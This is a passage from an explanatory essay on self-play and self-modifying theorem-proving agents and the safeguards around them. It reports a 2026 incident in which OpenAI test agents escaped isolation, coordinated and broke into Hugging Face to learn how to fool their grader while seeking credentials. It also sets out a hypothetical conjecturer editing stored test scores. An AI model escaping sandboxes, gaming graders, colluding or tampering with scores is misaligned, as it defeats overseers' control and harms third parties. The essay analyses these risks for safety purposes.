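This seems to conflict with the collapse that Pu and colleagues found when invalid problems entered the training data. A likely explanation is that SOAR's trial training acts as a different kind of filter. A set of exercises that made a copy of the prover worse would earn a negative reward, and the trainer would discard that copy.

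Rewarding improvement doesn't ensure that any will follow. CompassPlay reports a single run of its altered version of SOAR, in which accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2% on coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% on mathematics.

The gains in the original experiments partly carried over to OlympiadBench, a collection that was not used in the reward. Training on problems from the MATH and HARP runs raised the share of OlympiadBench problems solved by about 6 and 3 percentage points respectively, compared with training on the hard problems alone. But only one of the two sets beat the problems written for a difficulty reward, and the other did about as well as those problems.

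It is harder to show that a gain came about in the intended way. A prover might score higher because it has learned to format its answers correctly. Sundaram and colleagues could discount formatting as the whole explanation because they had filtered the untrained conjecturer's problems for correct formatting too. In Lean, a prover might improve by learning to write shorter proofs that fit within its length limit, without learning any new mathematics. Lean would accept those proofs, and the measured gain would be real. To find out what the prover had learned, its developers would have to compare its proofs and failed attempts from before and after training.

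## Provers that can edit their own code or act on a computer

The episode, budget and checker replies share an unstated assumption that the system can only write statements for a training program to process. A line in the trainer's code ends each episode, a setting in a file fixes the budget, and the proof checker is a program on a disk. A conjecturer that only writes statements can't change any of these, whatever its goal. An agent, meaning a language model inside a program that lets it act repeatedly and see the results, might be able to change all of them if it can run commands on the same computer.

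### What each kind of system can do

The last column of the table lists ways each kind of system could raise the score developers use to judge a prover's ability, whether or not any system has done so.

| System | Actions open to it | Ways to raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecturer | Writes statements | Set useful practice |
| Agent that rewrites the program around its model | Changes prompts, tools, search and memory | Use better methods; call the model more often on each problem; exploit faults in the checker or scoring program |
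| Agent with a shell and a network | Runs commands and contacts other computers | Any of the above; find the test answers; alter the scores; obtain more computing power; get help from other systems |

A conjecturer can also raise its own reward without raising the prover's score, as CompassPlay's did by copying theorems. Some agents have a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Developers usually run these agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. As long as the agent can't escape it, the sandbox removes most of the options in the last row.

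### Lean agents that rewrite their own workflow

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built provers that rewrite the program around their language model. The model, made by DeepSeek, never changes. The provers can change the prompts, the order in which they try things, the tools for looking up lemmas, and the code that makes further changes. The first prover is deliberately crude. It asks the model for one proof and submits it, with no second try.

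New agents arise as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent uses the language model to rewrite a copy of its own program.
3. A short test confirms that the new program runs and returns output in the right form.
4. A program that the agents can't edit tests the child on 76 theorems, and Lean checks every proof.
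5. The child enters the archive with its score and can become a parent at once.

A child doesn't have to outscore its parent to enter the archive, and one accepted child solved only 3 of the 76 theorems. But an agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children, so weak agents are seldom chosen as parents. The run lasted 15 generations, each of which added up to three children to the archive.

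The set of test theorems changes too. It began with 27 very easy lemmas, 46 problems from miniF2F (a collection that ranges up to olympiad level) and 3 from the Putnam (a university competition). After each generation, if the best new agent, the "champion", solved more than 30% of the theorems, the system retires up to six that every agent in that generation solved. It replaces a retired theorem with one from the next difficulty level if the champion solved at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise with another from the same level. Li and colleagues describe the champion as revising the benchmark, but fixed rules determine the changes, and the champion affects them only through its results.

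To compare agents that faced different theorems, the system retests the champion on the new set and updates a difficulty coefficient c:

new c = old c × (champion's old solve rate / champion's new solve rate)

An agent's score is its solve rate times a factor c, which changes with the problem set to keep the champion's score the same. If the champion solved 40% of the old set and solves 32% of the new one, c rises from 1 to 1.25, and a later agent that solves 36% of the new set scores 0.45. By the end of the run, c had reached 3.17.

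That figure probably overstates how much harder the theorems became. The system picks the champion for its high score, which is probably partly luck, and if the champion scores lower on the retest because that luck didn't repeat, the formula counts the drop as added difficulty. The formula also gives a champion no reason to do well on the retest, because a poor result leaves its own score unchanged and raises the scores of later agents, which may include its descendants. Li and colleagues report no agent that exploited this.

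On 244 miniF2F theorems that played no part in selection, the first agent solved 12.7% and the best agent from generation 15 solved 45.1%. In a comparison run with a fixed benchmark of 76 theorems, the best agent solved 32.0%. This is weak evidence that changing the benchmark caused the difference. Li and colleagues ran each version once, and they tested nine agents from the changing-benchmark run but two from the fixed one, which gave the changing-benchmark run more chances at a high score. An agent from generation 2, when the benchmark had hardly changed, already solved 38.9%, while one from generation 9 solved 11.9%, fewer than the first agent. Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed workflow built around a different model, solves 99.2%.

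The successful agents mostly learned to repair proofs. They submitted a proof, read Lean's error message and tried again, using tools to confirm that a lemma existed before they used it. Later agents were also quick to use a Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code. A proof that relies on this command depends on the compiler being correct as well as on Lean's small core. Selection therefore favoured a method that requires trusting more software, though nobody reports a false proof from it.

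These agents could also increase the computation they spent on a theorem, which a conjecturer can't do. Several allowed themselves more repair attempts, and the agent that solved 3 of 76 had allowed itself 20 to 25. Li and colleagues didn't penalize the use of time or text, but they limited each theorem to 20 minutes. Long histories of failed attempts used up the time or overran the model's output limit, so selection eliminated the largest repair loops. The time limit worked because it was outside the code the agents could edit.

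Neither the reward nor the selection rule measures improvement. An agent that solves 40% of the theorems gets the same score whether its parent solved 10% or 39%. Selection can still favour improvement indirectly, because children inherit the code that writes the next version. A line of agents with better rewriting code will tend to have higher-scoring descendants, which the system will copy more often. This outer loop resembles the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where copying successful learners favoured behaviour that brought rewards later. The agents do not yet invent their own theorems, although Li and colleagues want them to eventually.

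The agents rewrite code that runs close to the scoring program, so Li and colleagues ignore what an agent reports about its own success. The protected scoring program rechecks each proof against the original statement. It rejects proofs that contain placeholders for missing steps or commands that could swap in an easier theorem. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of the files, and the system blocks or reverses any change to protected files.

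One agent ran into these protections while trying to improve. It built an index of lemmas that had to start another process, which the rules forbade, and the agent crashed on nearly every theorem. Its successor dropped the index. The index was an ordinary engineering idea that happened to need a forbidden action, so an agent can attempt something forbidden without any interest in getting around its limits.

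### Agents that rewrite how they improve

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, focused on the improvement procedure itself. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent performs tasks such as predicting whether a conference will accept a paper, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. As in the Lean system, the underlying language model stays fixed.

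The loop is also similar. The system picks parent agents from an archive, each parent's meta agent produces a modified version, and the system tests that version and keeps it if it runs. Selection favours agents with high task scores and agents with few children. For example, an agent with three children whose score equals the average of the top three scores is about as likely to be picked as a childless agent scoring 0.2 lower.

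To measure how good a meta agent is at improving other agents, Zhang and colleagues introduce improvement@k, or imp@k. They fix the meta agent, let it produce up to k new task agents from a given starting agent and its descendants, and choose the best by its score on a validation set. Then

imp@k = test score of the chosen agent − test score of the starting agent

This measure has the same form as SOAR's reward, with a meta agent's edits in place of a conjecturer's problems. But Zhang and colleagues use it only to evaluate agents after a run, so no agent receives it as a reward.

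The experimenters used it to test whether skill at improving carries over to a new subject. The hyperagents first evolved on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then had 50 rounds to improve at grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The experimenters also transferred each part separately. The table gives medians over five runs.

| What they transferred | imp@50 |
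|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the hyperagents had learned a way of improving programs that also worked in subjects they hadn't practised on. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the starting agents scored zero for not giving their answers in the required form, and some of the 0.63 therefore reflects learning to format an answer. With 200 rounds and a meta agent that could keep changing, runs that began from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from the original one reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant, so the transferred procedure seems mainly to have saved time.

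The experimenters selected for improvement only between runs, when choosing which hyperagent to transfer. They took the one whose descendants had improved most on it, giving less weight to gains that took more generations. Within a run, selection used only task scores. A developer could instead select parents by imp@k throughout, which would favour agents that are better at improving others, but scoring each agent would then require generating up to k more.

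Even without such a reward, the hyperagents came to treat improvement as an explicit aim. The meta agent's original instruction was only to modify any part of the code. One later version replaced this with "You are a meta agent tasked with improving the agent system", followed by an analysis of past results. A language model could easily guess that the experimenters wanted improvement, because the surrounding files contained evaluation results and the name "meta agent". But the aim is written in the program, so we don't have to infer it from the system's behaviour.

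Some versions also planned around the number of rounds left, which the system gave the meta agent. One version wrote itself a rule to attempt fundamental changes when more than five rounds remained and to make only safe corrections in the last two. A system behaves this way when improvement is a means to another goal, as it is for the imaginary prover with only three hours left.

Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring program, the tasks, the language model and the number of rounds outside the agents' control. The agents' shell ran in a sandbox with limits on time, memory and computation and no general internet access. The experimenters hid the test problems, logged the agents' actions and supervised the runs. They warn that hiding the test doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores used in selection.

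In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, so an agent could in principle have favoured its own descendants. The agents instead wrote familiar search rules that balanced high scores against neglected candidates. These rules did slightly better than random choice and slightly worse than the researchers' own rule, but neither difference was statistically significant. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all these settings, and the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

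### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents with much wider powers escaped from a test at OpenAI. Each agent had its own task, which was to retrieve hidden data by exploiting a specified software fault. Each also had a limited budget and an automated score, and was supposed to work alone without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

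METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the best evidence about the agents' motive. METR evaluates AI systems, and its two investigators worked with one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents already had a way to work out the hidden data without doing them. But they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject data obtained in the wrong way.

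They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the effort did not improve their scores.

The finding about motive is somewhat uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which made mistakes. But the transcripts included the attackers' written reasoning, and OpenAI also describes agents that kept working because they were thinking about how to pass the grader.

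Bostrom's argument about bounded goals closely fits this case. Passing the task was the best an agent could do, and many already had the data they needed to pass. They kept going because they doubted that the data would count, much as Bostrom's paperclip machine keeps checking its total. Having a maximum score gave them no reason to stop while they were unsure of reaching it.

The individual budgets didn't limit the group either. One agent handed its notes to another that had the same task and far more budget left, and the group could keep using what an agent had found after that agent's run ended. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR describes recruiters that sought out agents with little budget left, which had little to lose. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials because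 these might be useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents with many different goals to seek these kinds of resources.

The incident is limited evidence about provers for two reasons. First, the agents were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, not proving theorems, so breaking into computers was close to their assigned task, and they were good at it. Second, no published account says they were rewarded for learning progress. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the reward as solving the test's questions. OpenAI points to an earlier training run that reinforced complicated forms of cheating, and METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The incident therefore shows that giving a capable agent a bounded, scored task doesn't necessarily limit the means it uses, but it provides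 no evidence about what a learning-progress reward would do.

The unsolved tasks in the test do have a counterpart in theorem proving. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Self-play also produces statements that nobody can prove, but at present the trainer moves on after a few failed attempts. A prover with days to work on a statement, access to a shell and no way to report that the statement looks false would be in a situation more like that of OpenAI's agents.

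### How much the narrow actions contribute

Present conjecturers are limited in what they can do, and this protects people from them. Even if SOAR's conjecturer had the dangerous goal of improving the prover forever and by any means, it would have no way to obtain a processor or delay a shutdown, though it could waste the prover's practice with the problems it wrote.

Suppose instead that SOAR's reward stayed the same but the conjecturer had a shell on the computer that stores the test scores. In the earlier example, the prover went from solving 2 of the 64 reference problems to solving 5, which gave the conjecturer a reward of about 0.047. If the conjecturer changed the stored 5 to 64, its reward would be 62/64, or about 0.97, roughly twenty times as much. Training would strongly reinforce the edit if the conjecturer ever happened to make it, and the limits on SOAR's objective would not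 prevent this.

The safety of present conjecturers therefore comes mostly from their narrow range of actions, and partly from the modest abilities of the small models used. The objective matters less, though it affects how much practice they waste and how far ahead training encourages them to plan.

Developers have good reason to add tools, since the agents built by Li and colleagues improved mainly by reading Lean's error messages and looking up lemmas. Neither requires a network connection or the ability to edit scores, so a developer could allow error messages and lemma search while keeping the trainer, the reference set and the final proof check on a separate machine that the prover can't reach.
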